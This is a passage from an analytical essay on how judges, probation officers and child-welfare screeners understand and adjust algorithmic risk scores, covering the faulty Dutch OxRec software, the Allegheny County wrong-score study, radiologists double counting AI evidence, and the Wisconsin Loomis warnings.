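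A limited search found no study that asks judges or probation officers to rank a tool's inputs and compares their answers with the real weights. Two recent projects surveyed judges and other criminal-legal professionals about other questions. *Multi-study examination of criminal-legal professionals' use of risk assessments in pretrial decision-making* surveyed 146 professionals, about 12 of them judges, on how other pretrial practices affect release decisions. *Risk Perception and Risk Communication* gave case descriptions to 298 judges, pretrial officers and lawyers, and varied whether the risk appeared as a single percentage or a range.

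The missing study would be fairly simple to run with the PSA, because its point values are public. Researchers could give judges and pretrial officers a list containing the nine real inputs and ten plausible false ones, such as employment, and ask which ones count. They would need to do this without a PSA report in view. A simple measure would be:

knowledge of inputs = share of real inputs chosen − share of false inputs chosen

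Someone who chose eight of the nine real inputs and five of the ten false ones would score 0.89 − 0.50 = 0.39, and someone who chose everything would score zero.

The researchers could then test knowledge of the weights with pairs of facts. For example, they could ask whether being 20 instead of 40 adds more to the new-arrest score than a prior felony conviction does. It does, because age adds 2 points and the conviction adds 1. To test knowledge of the drivers, they could ask which input best explains the differences between defendants' scores in that court, and check the answers against the court's records.

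The participants should be a random sample of users, since volunteers may know more than their colleagues. Virginia would be another good place to run the study, because its tools also have public point values and give youth a lot of weight. Outside researchers would need the company's help to run the study on COMPAS, because without published weights they couldn't check users' answers.

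## Whether users noticed when two tools miscalculated

Staff who don't know exactly what a tool counts may still sense when a score is wrong. Two tools that had faults while in use offer a test of this. Dutch probation officers used OxRec with swapped formulas for about seven years. Call screeners in Allegheny County used their child welfare score while a database error set some of its inputs to zero.

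The three views predict different results. If people defer too much, they will follow wrong scores about as often as right ones. If they mainly misunderstand the score, they will miss errors that only someone who knows the formula could spot, and may assume the score covers facts it leaves out. If they mostly discount scores, an error in the score will barely change their decisions, because they are deciding from the file.

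Someone who never looks at the score will still agree with correct scores more often than with wrong ones, because correct scores fit the file better. So when users disagree with wrong scores, it is a sign of good checking only if separate evidence shows that they use the score at all.

### The faults in OxRec

Inspectie JenV found three faults in OxRec's program code that had been there since the Dutch probation organisations began using the tool in 2018. The software swapped the formulas for people who had been in detention and people who had not, so it understated the risk of the first group and overstated the risk of the second. It also treated anyone detained for less than six months as not detained. For these people the two mistakes cancelled out, because the swap gave them the correct formula, the one for detained people.

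The other fault was in the weight for drug misuse, which was 0.512 for general reoffending instead of the published 0.571. As multipliers, these are about 1.67 and 1.77. If a drug user's chance of reoffending should have been 40 percent, this mistake alone would have lowered it to about 38 percent, a difference too small to notice on a screen.

Two more problems came from how the probation organisations had adapted the tool. The original OxRec asked about migration background, and the organisations dropped the question so that the tool would not distinguish directly by ethnicity. Nobody recalculated the other weights to make up for the missing input. Instead, the software gave everyone 30.75 percent of the weight for a migration background, because 30.75 percent of the Swedish prisoners in the original data had one. That may be right on average for a group, but it is wrong for each person,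 who either has a migration background or does not.

The other problem was the missing input for severe mental illness. OxRec includes a question about psychological problems in general, so an officer who had interviewed someone with psychosis could easily have thought that answering "yes" there covered it. That officer would have misunderstood what the score contains, but the inspectorate does not say whether any officers made this mistake.

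Officers also defined 11 of the 13 inputs differently from the developers. In the Swedish data, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, whereas Dutch officers also counted volunteering and looking after children. When the developers tested the tool on 15,401 Dutch people, it greatly overestimated reoffending, so they lowered everyone's result by the same factor. The tool was also worse than in Sweden at telling apart people who reoffended and people who did not, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

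Even a correctly programmed OxRec would therefore have made many poor predictions. The inspectorate calls a risk category wrong when it differs from the one the developers' formula would have given, regardless of what the person later did.

### What the simulation measured

The inspectorate estimated the effect of these problems with a simulation. It generated every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, and calculated the risk for each one twice, once as the developers intended and once as the Dutch software did.

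| Result of the simulation | General reoffending | Violent reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Right category | 78.8% | 94.2% |
| Category too low | 14.4% | 4.2% |
| Category too high | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| Average underestimate | 4.9 points | 1.0 point |
| Average overestimate | 6.2 points | 0.8 points |

The percentage was always at least slightly wrong, but the category changed only when the error moved the percentage across a cutoff. For general reoffending, a 35 percent chance that should have been 37 percent is "medium" either way. The errors were smaller for violent reoffending because the formulas for detained and non-detained people differ less there.

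These figures give every combination of answers equal weight, whether it fits thousands of defendants or none, so the real error rate could be well above or below 21 percent. In its press release *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid nevertheless says that the faults led to a wrong risk assessment in about a quarter of the recommendations. The simulation can't support that claim, because the inspectorate did not recalculate the scores of real people.

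The direction of the errors might also have been different in practice. In the simulation, the software understated the risk of general reoffending in 75 percent of combinations. Three of OxRec's four possible answers for length of detention are for six months or more. If the simulation used all four equally often, three-quarters of its combinations described people detained for at least six months, whose risk the swap understated. But probation officers also used OxRec for suspects and for convicted people who had never been detained, and the swap raised their scores. If most real cases were like that, the software may have overstated risk more often than it understated it.

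### How probation officers used the score

Officers had to complete OxRec for every suspect or convicted person, after gathering information on matters such as work and housing. According to the training material, the tool supplemented their judgement, and they could depart from it if they gave reasons.

But a training podcast also told officers that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. An officer who believed this would have little reason to trust their own doubts about a score. The podcast said that if OxRec rated someone low risk and the officer thought the risk was medium, the officer could check whether the percentage was only a point or two short of medium and adjust their own judgement accordingly. The software was not precise enough for this, since its errors for general reoffending averaged about 5 points in the simulation.

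The inspectorate also interviewed five probation officers. Officers said that OxRec counted as much as their own assessment in the final judgement, saved them some thinking and explaining, and could settle doubtful cases. But some said that they still had to justify their assessment in full and could depart from the score. The interviews show that some officers relied on OxRec, but five are too few to establish how common this was.

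The probation organisations funded a larger analysis, *Validatiestudie risico- en beschermende factoren van de RISC* (van den Berg, Bruggeman and colleagues, 2021). According to the inspectorate, it found that the OxRec score and the person's criminal history had the most influence on the officer's final judgement. For violent reoffending, the score mattered most. The researchers still concluded that OxRec was not decisive. Their result is hard to interpret because officers and OxRec use many of the same facts.

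### What the 78 percent could mean

Officers' final judgements matched OxRec in 78 percent of about 43,500 uses a year, so they disagreed with it about 9,600 times a year. The agreement rate doesn't show whether they were rejecting the scores that were wrong.

Suppose officers assess 1,000 people and, as in the simulation, OxRec gives 210 of them the wrong category. Two very different groups of officers could both agree with OxRec 78 percent of the time.

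| Officers | Agree with the 790 right categories | Agree with the 210 wrong categories | Total agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every wrong category | 780 | 0 | 780 |
| Cannot tell right from wrong | 616 | 164 | 780 |

The first row describes almost perfect checking and the second describes none.

A comparison with other tools doesn't show whether officers noticed the errors either. Officers agreed 82.1 percent of the time with a set of three tools for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. The inspectorate found no faults in their software, which also displayed the points for each answer. Officers may have agreed with OxRec slightly less often because they sensed something was wrong. But officers who assess sexual offending get about six months of special training, and the tools use different risk categories, so the gap could have other causes.

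The inspectorate did not examine how much OxRec affected officers' advice, or how prosecutors and courts weighed that advice. It found 97 published court rulings that mention an OxRec estimate. All of these estimates were for general reoffending, where the errors were larger. There may be many more such rulings, because the Dutch courts publish only some of them. A mention doesn't show that the score affected the sentence.

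It seems clear that nobody using OxRec identified the faults, which the inspectorate says went unnoticed for years. In 2020 an outside observer, the law professor Gijs van Dijck, warned of a different problem, that the tool's neighbourhood score could act as a stand-in for ethnicity. The probation organisations replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, and they took no steps to measure possible discrimination. The inspectorate now considers both the neighbourhood score and income likely to disadvantage people with a migration background. Van Dijck could examine the choice of inputs because the developers had published the formula. The published formula would not have revealed the swap, which was in the probation organisations' own software.

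### The official response

The inspectorate told the probation organisations about its first findings in July 2025. They corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused their use of OxRec on 12 February 2026, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). At the usual rate, officers would have used the tool about 25,000 times between the warning and the pause.

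Correcting only the swap could have given the wrong formula to people detained for less than six months, who had been getting the right one because two mistakes cancelled out. The letter says the organisations made several adjustments but names only the correction of the swap. It also promises a full check of the software before anyone uses OxRec again.

When a member of parliament asked why the pause had not come sooner, the state secretary for justice answered that the change affected many officers' daily work and that preparing new working arrangements took time (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Struijs (50PLUS) aan de Staatssecretaris*, 2026). During the pause, officers assess risk without OxRec, and a colleague may review their judgement instead. OxRec evidently mattered enough to officers' work that removing it took months of preparation, although the probation organisations describe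 it as a "mirror" for the officer's own view.

The state secretary also said that nobody could establish whether the faults had led officers to give different advice, because their judgement can't be reconstructed. That is true of any one defendant, but researchers could look for a pattern across many cases. The inspectorate says that the organisations could have used the data collected since 2018 to recalculate OxRec's weights. If those data include each person's answers and the officer's final judgement, researchers could work out the correct categories and see whether officers departed from wrong categories more often than from correct ones.

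Another member asked whether there were known cases of people wrongly receiving heavier punishment because of an algorithm's estimate. In Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van het lid Coenradie (JA21) aan de Staatssecretaris* (2026), the state secretary answered no and referred to the ministry's earlier letter for the explanation. That letter says the effect on advice cannot be established, so the answer is not evidence that no such cases exist.

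In December 2025, the government's Algorithm Register listed the tool as "in use". By mid-February 2026, the tool was "in development" and its Dutch validation was being repeated, according to the register's entry, *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*. The state secretary expected to update parliament in autumn 2026. A limited search in early December found neither that update nor any announcement that OxRec was back in use.

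### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined what call screeners did when Allegheny County's tool displayed the wrong score. There is no equivalent analysis for OxRec.

At the time, the tool predicted the chance that each child named in a report of possible abuse or neglect would be removed from home, and the chance of another report. It turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and displayed the highest. If any child's removal score was 18 or more, the tool labelled the case a mandatory investigation. A screener could still close the case without investigating, but only with a supervisor's approval.

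The fault was in the database queries that supplied the inputs. These queries sometimes returned zero for facts that were in the county's records, so the tool might calculate a family's score as if part of its history did not exist. De-Arteaga and colleagues later recalculated what the scores should have been. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

The researchers compared decisions from January 2015 to July 2016, before the tool was in use, with decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. They left out cases with no score, cases the law required the county to investigate, and cases with an investigation already open. This left 11,802 cases.

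Screeners did use the tool. They investigated about 45 percent of cases both before and after they had it, but they chose different cases. Among cases whose correct score meant a mandatory investigation, the share they investigated rose from 58 to 71 percent.

They also treated right and wrong scores differently.

| Displayed result | Correct result | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| Score of 11–15 | Higher than displayed | Almost 60% |
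| Score of 11–15 | Same as or lower than displayed | About 30% |
| Mandatory investigation | All cases with this label | 66% |
| Mandatory investigation | Not mandatory | 57% |

Among cases with similar displayed scores, screeners investigated about twice as often when the score was too low. If they had followed the score blindly, the rates would have been similar. Among cases that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low.

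The later investigations suggest that the screeners had picked the right cases. Among investigated cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose scores had been underestimated, compared with 15 percent of the others.

Screeners were much less successful with scores that were too high. They were less likely to investigate overestimated cases only at the top of the scale, and they still investigated 57 percent of the cases the tool had wrongly labelled mandatory. Some of these were probably commission errors, but a case whose correct score was just below the cutoff could still deserve an investigation.

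One reason for the difference may be that a false zero hides something a screener can find, such as an earlier report about the same family, while a score that is too high may leave no such clue. Screeners may also prefer an unnecessary visit to leaving a child in danger. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a Maryland study that found the opposite. When human error produced wrong sentencing recommendations, judges tended to discount those that were too high, but were more likely to follow those that were too low for violent offences. The errors people resist may therefore depend on which kind of mistake they would rather make.

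### Doubts about the Allegheny result

The Allegheny result might partly reflect how the researchers worked out the correct scores, because they recalculated them later, after some of the records had changed. For instance, staff might have named a different person as the perpetrator after the tool first ran. If investigations added facts that raised the recalculated score, the investigated cases would look as if the tool had underestimated them, even if the screener had noticed nothing. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected scores less than the false zeros did, but their main comparisons include both.

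If the steady rate among the highest-risk cases means the displayed score did not affect screeners' decisions, it is also unclear why they investigated more of these cases once they had the tool. Perhaps having it made them read the records more carefully. The changed records could also explain part of the pattern. The study compares past decisions and did not assign scores at random, so it cannot separate these explanations.

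Even with these doubts, the study is strong evidence against the claim that people always accept wrong scores as readily as right ones. It covered trained staff deciding about real children, and the difference between 60 and 30 percent is large.

But the screeners don't seem to have recognised that the tool was broken. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that they might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed its inputs, which implies that they didn't. Screeners could reject a score that didn't fit a particular family without realising that the same fault affected other families' scores.

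### Why the users may have differed

Neither group seems to have discovered that its tool was faulty. Only the Allegheny study tested whether users rejected individual wrong scores. The Dutch officers might have rejected wrong scores just as well, though there are several reasons to doubt it.

The most important difference between the two cases is whether users had access to evidence of the error. In Allegheny, the tool had the wrong facts, and screeners could see the right ones in the county's records. With OxRec, officers entered the facts themselves and the software then used the wrong formula, so an officer who suspected a mistake and rechecked all thirteen answers could have found every one correct. By Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, following such a score is automation bias only if the user had access to evidence against it, and most officers had no access to the swapped formulas.

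The organisations that ran the software could have found evidence of the faults by entering the same invented person as detained and as not detained, then comparing the results with the published formula. The inspectorate found that these organisations did not have enough software tests to catch the faults.

The size of the errors probably mattered too. A very low score for a family with a long history of reports looks wrong, but an officer has no such reason to question a 34 percent chance of reoffending that should be 39 percent. Most of the errors in Allegheny were small as well, but some were large enough for screeners to notice.

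Feedback would not have helped an individual officer much. Probation officers often don't find out whether the people they assess reoffend. Even an officer who did would need to follow about 360 people with the same score to distinguish a true reoffending rate of 39 percent from a predicted 34 percent with reasonable confidence. The organisations had enough cases to do this, but did not regularly compare OxRec's predictions with actual reoffending. In Allegheny, an investigation soon led to a decision about whether to offer services, but the study did not test whether screeners learned from these decisions.

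The rules on departing from the score do not explain the difference. Dutch officers had to give reasons for departing from OxRec, while Allegheny screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close the cases with the highest removal scores. Users' confidence in their own judgment may have mattered more. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that the screeners had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and question whether people hired later would do as well. OxRec had been in use for seven years when the inspectorate investigated it, so some probation officers may never have worked without it.

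## How a wrong belief about the inputs changes a decision

A correctly calculated risk score can still lead to a bad decision. Judges know facts about a defendant besides the score, and how far each fact should change their estimate depends on whether the formula has already used it.

### Adjusting a score for other facts

The arithmetic is simplest in odds, which compare the chance that something will happen with the chance that it won't. A 40 percent chance of reoffending means odds of 40 to 60, or 2 to 3. Another fact about the defendant changes the odds like this:

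new odds = odds from the score × multiplier for the fact

The multiplier is how common the fact is among people who reoffend, divided by how common it is among people who don't, counting only people with the same inputs as the defendant. If criminal record is an input, everyone counted has the same record, so knowing it adds nothing and its multiplier is 1.

Suppose a tool that counts prior convictions gives a defendant with a long record a 40 percent chance of reoffending. A judge who doesn't know that the tool counts convictions might double the odds because of the record, from 2:3 to 4:3, which raises the estimate to 57 percent. The estimate should have stayed at 40 percent, because the tool had already counted the record.

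Suppose the defendant has also threatened a witness. The tool leaves this out, but it should multiply the odds by 1.5. The odds become 3 to 3, or 50 percent. A judge who assumes that the score already includes the threat, much as a Dutch probation officer might have assumed that OxRec covered psychosis, stays at 40 percent.

A judge can make either mistake, or both:

| | Ignores the threat | Adjusts for the threat |
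|---|---|---|
| Leaves the record alone | 40% | 50% (correct) |
| Counts the record again | 57% | 67% |

The estimate of a judge who makes both mistakes is only 7 points too high, because the mistakes partly cancel. Correcting just one of them can make the estimate worse. If a colleague mentions that the tool ignores threats, but not that it counts convictions, the judge's estimate rises to 67 percent.

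A formula can partly account for many facts that are not among its inputs. Suppose a tool counts age but not employment. If young people are more often out of work, the weight for age already includes some of the effect of unemployment. Unemployment might double the odds of reoffending in the whole population but multiply them by only 1.3 among people of the same age. A judge who correctly notices that employment is missing, and doubles the odds for an unemployed defendant, would count part of its effect twice.

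The judge also has to decide whether a missing fact predicts anything. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, a review of research on judges and risk tools, give remorse and a gang tattoo as examples of things a judge can see and an algorithm can't. They also warn that judges react to cues that predict little or nothing, such as a defendant's demeanour. But demeanour may be a judge's main evidence of remorse, so it is hard to consider remorse while ignoring demeanour.

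### Getting the risk right and the blame wrong

A wrong belief about the inputs can also affect a decision without changing the risk estimate. Stevenson and Slobogin worry that judges may take a high score as a sign of bad character when it mostly reflects youth. Such a judge can accept the 40 percent estimate and still give too long a sentence, because the mistake is about how much the defendant is to blame. Experiments that ask people only for a probability can't detect this mistake.

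Stevenson and Slobogin suggest that mental illness, substance abuse and lack of education could cause the same problem, since each may raise risk and reduce blame. They also point out that telling judges that youth is a risk factor may not be enough, because judges may still not know how much it contributed to a particular score. A judge who knew only that scores depend heavily on youth might make the opposite mistake and excuse a 19-year-old whose score came mostly from three robberies.

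### Radiologists who shared evidence with an AI

The most detailed evidence on double counting comes from radiology. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026; first version released July 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists estimate the probability of different conditions from past patients' chest X-rays. The researchers varied whether the radiologists saw an AI system's probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as vital signs and lab results.

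Before starting, the radiologists learned that the AI used only the X-ray. They also saw its output for 50 example patients and had to pass a comprehension test. The researchers relied on five experienced chest specialists for the correct answers. They measured error as the distance between a radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, which was either 0 or 1.

The AI was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its probabilities, they moved their own estimates closer to them, reducing the average gap by 18 percent, but their diagnoses did not become significantly more accurate. Seeing the AI's probabilities helped them when it gave a condition a low probability, and hurt them when it gave an intermediate one.

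The clinical history reduced average error by 4 percent, and the researchers found no sign that it helped less when the AI's probabilities were on the screen. If the radiologists had assumed that the AI already covered the history, they would probably have used it less. So there is no evidence that they made the same mistake as the judge who ignores the threat, perhaps because they knew that the AI didn't have the history.

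They did make the other mistake. Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists' answers with those of an ideal user who combined both sources correctly. Written in odds, the model that fitted best was:

final odds = (radiologist's own odds)^0.88 × (multiplier from the AI)^0.26

For an ideal user, both powers would be 1. The 0.26 means radiologists gave the AI far too little weight. Suppose a radiologist's own odds are 1 to 4, a probability of 20 percent, and the AI has found separate evidence that should multiply those odds by 4. The correct probability is then 50 percent, but this formula gives about 30 percent.

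The radiologists also misjudged the multiplier itself. In the best-fitting model, they treated the AI's result as independent of what they had seen, although both came from the same X-ray. This mistake can move an estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose a condition affects 20 percent of patients, and the AI gives a patient a 30 percent chance of having it. Alone, that result is a reason to raise the estimate. But if the radiologist has already seen a suspicious shadow, the AI has probably detected the same shadow and still reached only 30 percent. That may be unusually low for patients with such a shadow, in which case the radiologist should lower the estimate.

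Agarwal and colleagues calculated that treating the two sources as independent would move radiologists in the wrong direction in 22.5 percent of assessments. In those cases, seeing the AI's probability increased their average error by 0.042. In another 25.1 percent, assuming independence would move them in the right direction without overshooting, and their error fell by 0.095. In the rest, it would move them in the right direction but might overshoot, and their error rose by 0.032. Weighted by the number of cases, these changes almost cancel, which explains how the AI could influence radiologists without improving their average accuracy.

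The radiologists both discounted the AI and double counted evidence, so no single view of how people use scores fully explains these results. Discounting the AI probably limited the harm from double counting, since someone who gives a score little weight can't double count much of it.

The radiologists also made these mistakes after learning what the AI's input was, which suggests that a list of inputs may not prevent double counting. But an X-ray contains many details, and they didn't know which ones had influenced the AI. Similarly, a judge who knows that a tool uses "criminal history" doesn't know which convictions count, or how much, until someone explains. Agarwal and colleagues do not establish whether the radiologists misunderstood the AI or understood it and combined the evidence badly.

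They propose having either the AI or the radiologist decide most cases alone. Courts can't easily do this, because a judge has to make the decision. Courts could withhold the score in some cases, but they would need to know in which cases it does harm.

### When shared evidence makes advice harmful

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to work out when this kind of double counting matters. In the model, the benefit of advice is the value of what it adds to the user's knowledge, minus the loss from using it badly. This benefit depends largely on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the user already has.

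When overlap is low, even a user who ignores the overlap benefits from the advice. When it is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes decisions worse, and only a good enough AI makes up for the user's double counting. When overlap is high, the best arrangement is always to let either the user or the AI decide alone.

This is discouraging for criminal justice, because a judge who has read the file has already seen much of what the tool uses. Most of the PSA's nine factors, for example, come from the defendant's criminal history and current charge. A judge who treats the score as a second opinion is therefore considering much of the same evidence again.

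Still, the model assumes a user who doesn't allow for the overlap at all. Judges who know the PSA is built from the record, or who give the score little weight, would do better. The model also measures only decision quality, so it leaves out other reasons for using a score, such as making judges more consistent with one another.

### Giving advice the same weight every time

People may also adjust scores badly out of habit, without holding any belief about the inputs. Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call one such habit naïve advice weighting. The person averages their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights every time, whether or not they have information that isn't available to the algorithm.

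Suppose a shop manager always forecasts sales halfway between their own estimate and an algorithm's, and the algorithm predicts sales of 100 for each of two products. The first product will be on special offer. The algorithm's inputs don't include the offer, but the manager knows about it and correctly expects sales of 140, so the halfway forecast of 120 is too low. The manager has no extra information about the second product but guesses 120, so the halfway forecast is 110, which is too high if the algorithm is right. The manager has relied on the algorithm too much for the first product and too little for the second.

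In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while able to see an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average in this way, which increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent. A judge with the same habit would double count a conviction in one case and give too little weight to a threat in another.

Besides habit, some of the bad adjustments came from not knowing what the algorithm had already covered. In a second experiment, telling people which features the algorithm used reduced their error by 25 percent, even though they still couldn't see how it combined them. In a third experiment, people were encouraged to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of information it lacked, which reduced their error by 34 percent.

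This is the rule from the odds example, where the judge starts from the score and adjusts it only for facts the score leaves out. The rule works well when the score is sound. With a faulty tool like OxRec, a probation officer who followed the rule would start from the wrong number.

### Reminding people what the model can't see

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested a more direct way to keep people from assuming that a model has accounted for a fact. They asked 664 people in the United States to predict the sale prices of houses in an unnamed town. Each participant saw eight facts about a house and a model's predicted price. The model used only five of those facts, leaving out the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and the rating of the materials and finish.

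Participants practised on 12 houses, learning the real price after each, and then predicted prices for another 12 without feedback. One group received no information about what the model lacked. Before starting, another group read which three facts the model lacked. A third group also saw those facts highlighted every time, with a note that the model didn't have them.

| Information about the missing facts | How much closer than the model to the real price |
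|---|---|
| None | $17,466 |
| At the start | $15,560 |
| At the start and with every house | $20,226 |

All three groups beat the model, but neither kind of prompt improved accuracy significantly. The single prompt at the start made predictions worse among people with little experience of browsing homes for sale. Holstein and colleagues think these people adjusted their predictions in unhelpful ways because they knew that something was missing. Constant reminders seem to have prevented this harm.

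The reminders did change how people reached their answers. Experienced participants often distrusted the model and relied on their own judgment of the house, but with constant reminders they did more to combine the model's price with the facts it lacked. One participant described starting from the model's price, assuming it was for a house with average materials and one or two bathrooms, and adjusting from there. This is close to the correct method, because when a model lacks a fact, its prediction in effect reflects a typical value for that fact.

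The reminders may have added little because participants could learn from the feedback. In all three groups, they learned to use the number of bathrooms and the quality rating. Holstein and colleagues also point out that eight facts are easy to look through, and that reminders might help more with a longer list.

A judge needs to know which facts a model lacks and how much they would improve its predictions. Adding heating to the house-price model raised its accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because other facts about the house already carried most of the same information. During practice, inexperienced participants who had read that heating was missing tried to use it. They had stopped by the test, presumably because they had learned from the real prices that it didn't help. A judge who gives a missing fact too much weight doesn't get this kind of feedback.

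Telling people only some of the inputs may also mislead them. In *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, Guo and Spiess (2026) model an algorithm that highlights a few facts about each case instead of making a prediction. A naive user considers only those facts, while a sophisticated one also considers why the algorithm chose them.

The same difference could matter if courts adopted Stevenson and Slobogin's proposal to list the three factors that contributed most to each score. Suppose a report lists a defendant's age, a pending charge and a missed court date. A sophisticated judge who knows that the tool counts violent convictions would infer that those convictions contributed less than the three listed factors. A naive judge might think the tool ignored violent convictions and adjust for them again.

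### Young defendants in Virginia

None of these experiments involved judges or tested whether people mistake youth for bad character. The closest field evidence is Stevenson and Doleac's research on Virginia, where judges treated young defendants less harshly than the sentencing tool recommended.

Judges in Virginia seem to have been more lenient with young defendants than with older ones who had similar scores, which weakens the claim that judges unknowingly punish youth. If they generally took a high score as evidence of bad character, and didn't realise that youth had raised it, we would expect them to have been at least as hard on the young defendants.

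But leniency doesn't prove that the judges understood the score. They knew each defendant's age and could have reduced the sentence because young people are less to blame, without knowing that the tool added points for youth. The reduction could also hide the mistake Stevenson and Slobogin describe. Suppose a judge takes 6 months off a sentence because the defendant is 19, then adds 4 months because the score makes him seem like a bad person. He still gets 2 months less than an older defendant would, but 4 months more than he should.

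Some young defendants probably received harsher sentences because of their age, since the tool's recommendation seems to have influenced some judges. A young defendant whose age put him over the cutoff would have lost the recommendation for an alternative to jail or prison. A judge may legitimately consider that youth raises risk, so the harsher sentence isn't necessarily a mistake. It would be a mistake if the judge didn't know why the score was high and would have decided differently knowing the reason.

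Virginia is also a weak test of the argument, because a judge who reads that the tool doesn't recommend an alternative sentence has less reason to think badly of the defendant's character than one who reads "high risk of violence". The result could be different with COMPAS, which uses a harsher label and whose weights, unlike those of Virginia's tool, are secret.

Courts also differ in how they treat young defendants. Stevenson and Slobogin cite Jaejong Wu and Cassia Spohn's review of about 60 studies, in which 57 percent found that older offenders received shorter sentences and 40 percent found longer ones. Wu and Spohn concluded that northern courts were more likely than southern ones to count youth against a defendant. Virginia's leniency may therefore not extend to other states, and harsh sentences for young people elsewhere wouldn't be evidence of a risk score's influence.

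Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions. If so, misunderstandings about inputs can't be changing average sentences much, though they could still matter a great deal to a particular 19-year-old. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also found little evidence on when judges improve decisions by departing from a tool. Court records alone can't easily provide that evidence, because they don't show what the judge thought the score contained.

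### An experiment on what judges are told

An experiment could settle this by varying only what judges are told about the inputs. Every judge would read the same case files, including each defendant's age and full record, and see the same risk scores. The researchers would tell some judges nothing about how the tool produced the scores. They would tell the others which facts it used, which relevant facts it left out, and what contributed most to each defendant's score. For each defendant, every judge would estimate the chance of reoffending, rate how much the defendant is to blame, and choose a sentence.

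The cases should include pairs of defendants who have the same score for different reasons, such as a 19-year-old with a short record and a 40-year-old with a long one. Some files should contain an important fact that the tool does not consider, such as a threat to a witness.

Each mistake would show up differently when judges learn what the score is based on. If judges double count criminal records, learning that the tool already includes them should lower their estimates of risk. If judges assume that the tool covers threats, learning that it doesn't should raise their estimates. If they mistake youth for bad character, learning that age produced most of the 19-year-old's score should lower their ratings of blame and shorten his sentence, while their estimates of his risk stay about the same.

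A statement such as "age contributed most to this score" also reminds the judge that the defendant is young, and the judge might give a shorter sentence for that reason alone. Another group of judges should therefore read an equally prominent note that gives the defendant's age without connecting it to the score. The difference between the two groups' decisions would show the effect of knowing that age contributed most to the score.

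If telling judges what the tool counts did not change their sentences, they might have known it already or might have been ignoring the score. To find out which, the researchers could ask a separate group of judges what they think the tool counts, and show another group the same files with different scores. Judges who ignore the score would give the same sentences whatever score they saw.

Recruiting enough judges would be difficult. Garrett and Monahan's survey of Virginia's circuit courts got 85 replies. If 85 judges were split between two groups and each decided one case, the experiment would have a good chance of detecting a difference only if it was large, about 0.6 standard deviations or more. Detecting a smaller difference would require several cases per judge, or judges from several states.

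## Whether warnings and duties to inform users work

Since 2016, Wisconsin has required that judges who see a COMPAS score at sentencing also get a written warning about it. The requirement came from *Loomis*, a case in which the defendant argued that he could not check the score used against him.

### The three arguments in *Loomis*

Prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, and the risk scores. His sentences totaled eleven years, six in confinement and five under supervision.

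Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his constitutional right to due process in three ways. He said that he could not check whether the information was accurate, that a score based on groups denied him an individualized sentence, and that COMPAS improperly considered his gender. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three arguments.

Loomis had difficulty challenging the accuracy of his scores because Northpointe kept the weights secret. The court answered that his report listed 21 questions and answers about his criminal history, such as his 12 previous arrests, and that he could have corrected any wrong answers. He had also seen the same report as the judge, and could have argued that other facts made the scores misleading. This is a good answer to the problem of false inputs, but it doesn't help a defendant whose answers are all correct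 and whose score comes from a faulty formula, as happened with OxRec.

The court agreed that letting the score decide the outcome might violate the defendant's right to an individualized sentence, but it thought a judge could use the score as one consideration among several. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10 percent of cases, and the court expected judges to use their discretion in the same way.

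Loomis and the state disagreed about how COMPAS used gender. Loomis said that gender counted towards the risk score, while the state said that COMPAS only compared men with other men and women with other women. The court decided that it didn't need to settle the disagreement. Men reoffend more often than women, so taking gender into account in some way makes the scores more accurate, and Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his gender.

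The state also benefited from the sentencing judge's later statement that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The court accepted this as evidence that the score had carried little or no weight.

### What the warnings leave out

The court barred judges from using a COMPAS score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be, and from treating it as the deciding factor in whether someone can live safely under supervision. Judges must also give other reasons that independently support the sentence. These limits are hard to apply because the court also allowed judges to use COMPAS to help divert low-risk offenders from prison, which is itself a decision about whether to imprison someone.

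Every presentence report that includes a COMPAS assessment must list these limits and give the judge five warnings:

- The developer has kept secret how COMPAS weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores rest on group data, so they can identify high-risk groups but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as higher risk.
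- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, nobody has yet tested it on Wisconsin's population, and such tools need constant monitoring.
- The Department of Corrections was meant to use COMPAS for treatment, supervision and parole, and the developer did not design it for sentencing.

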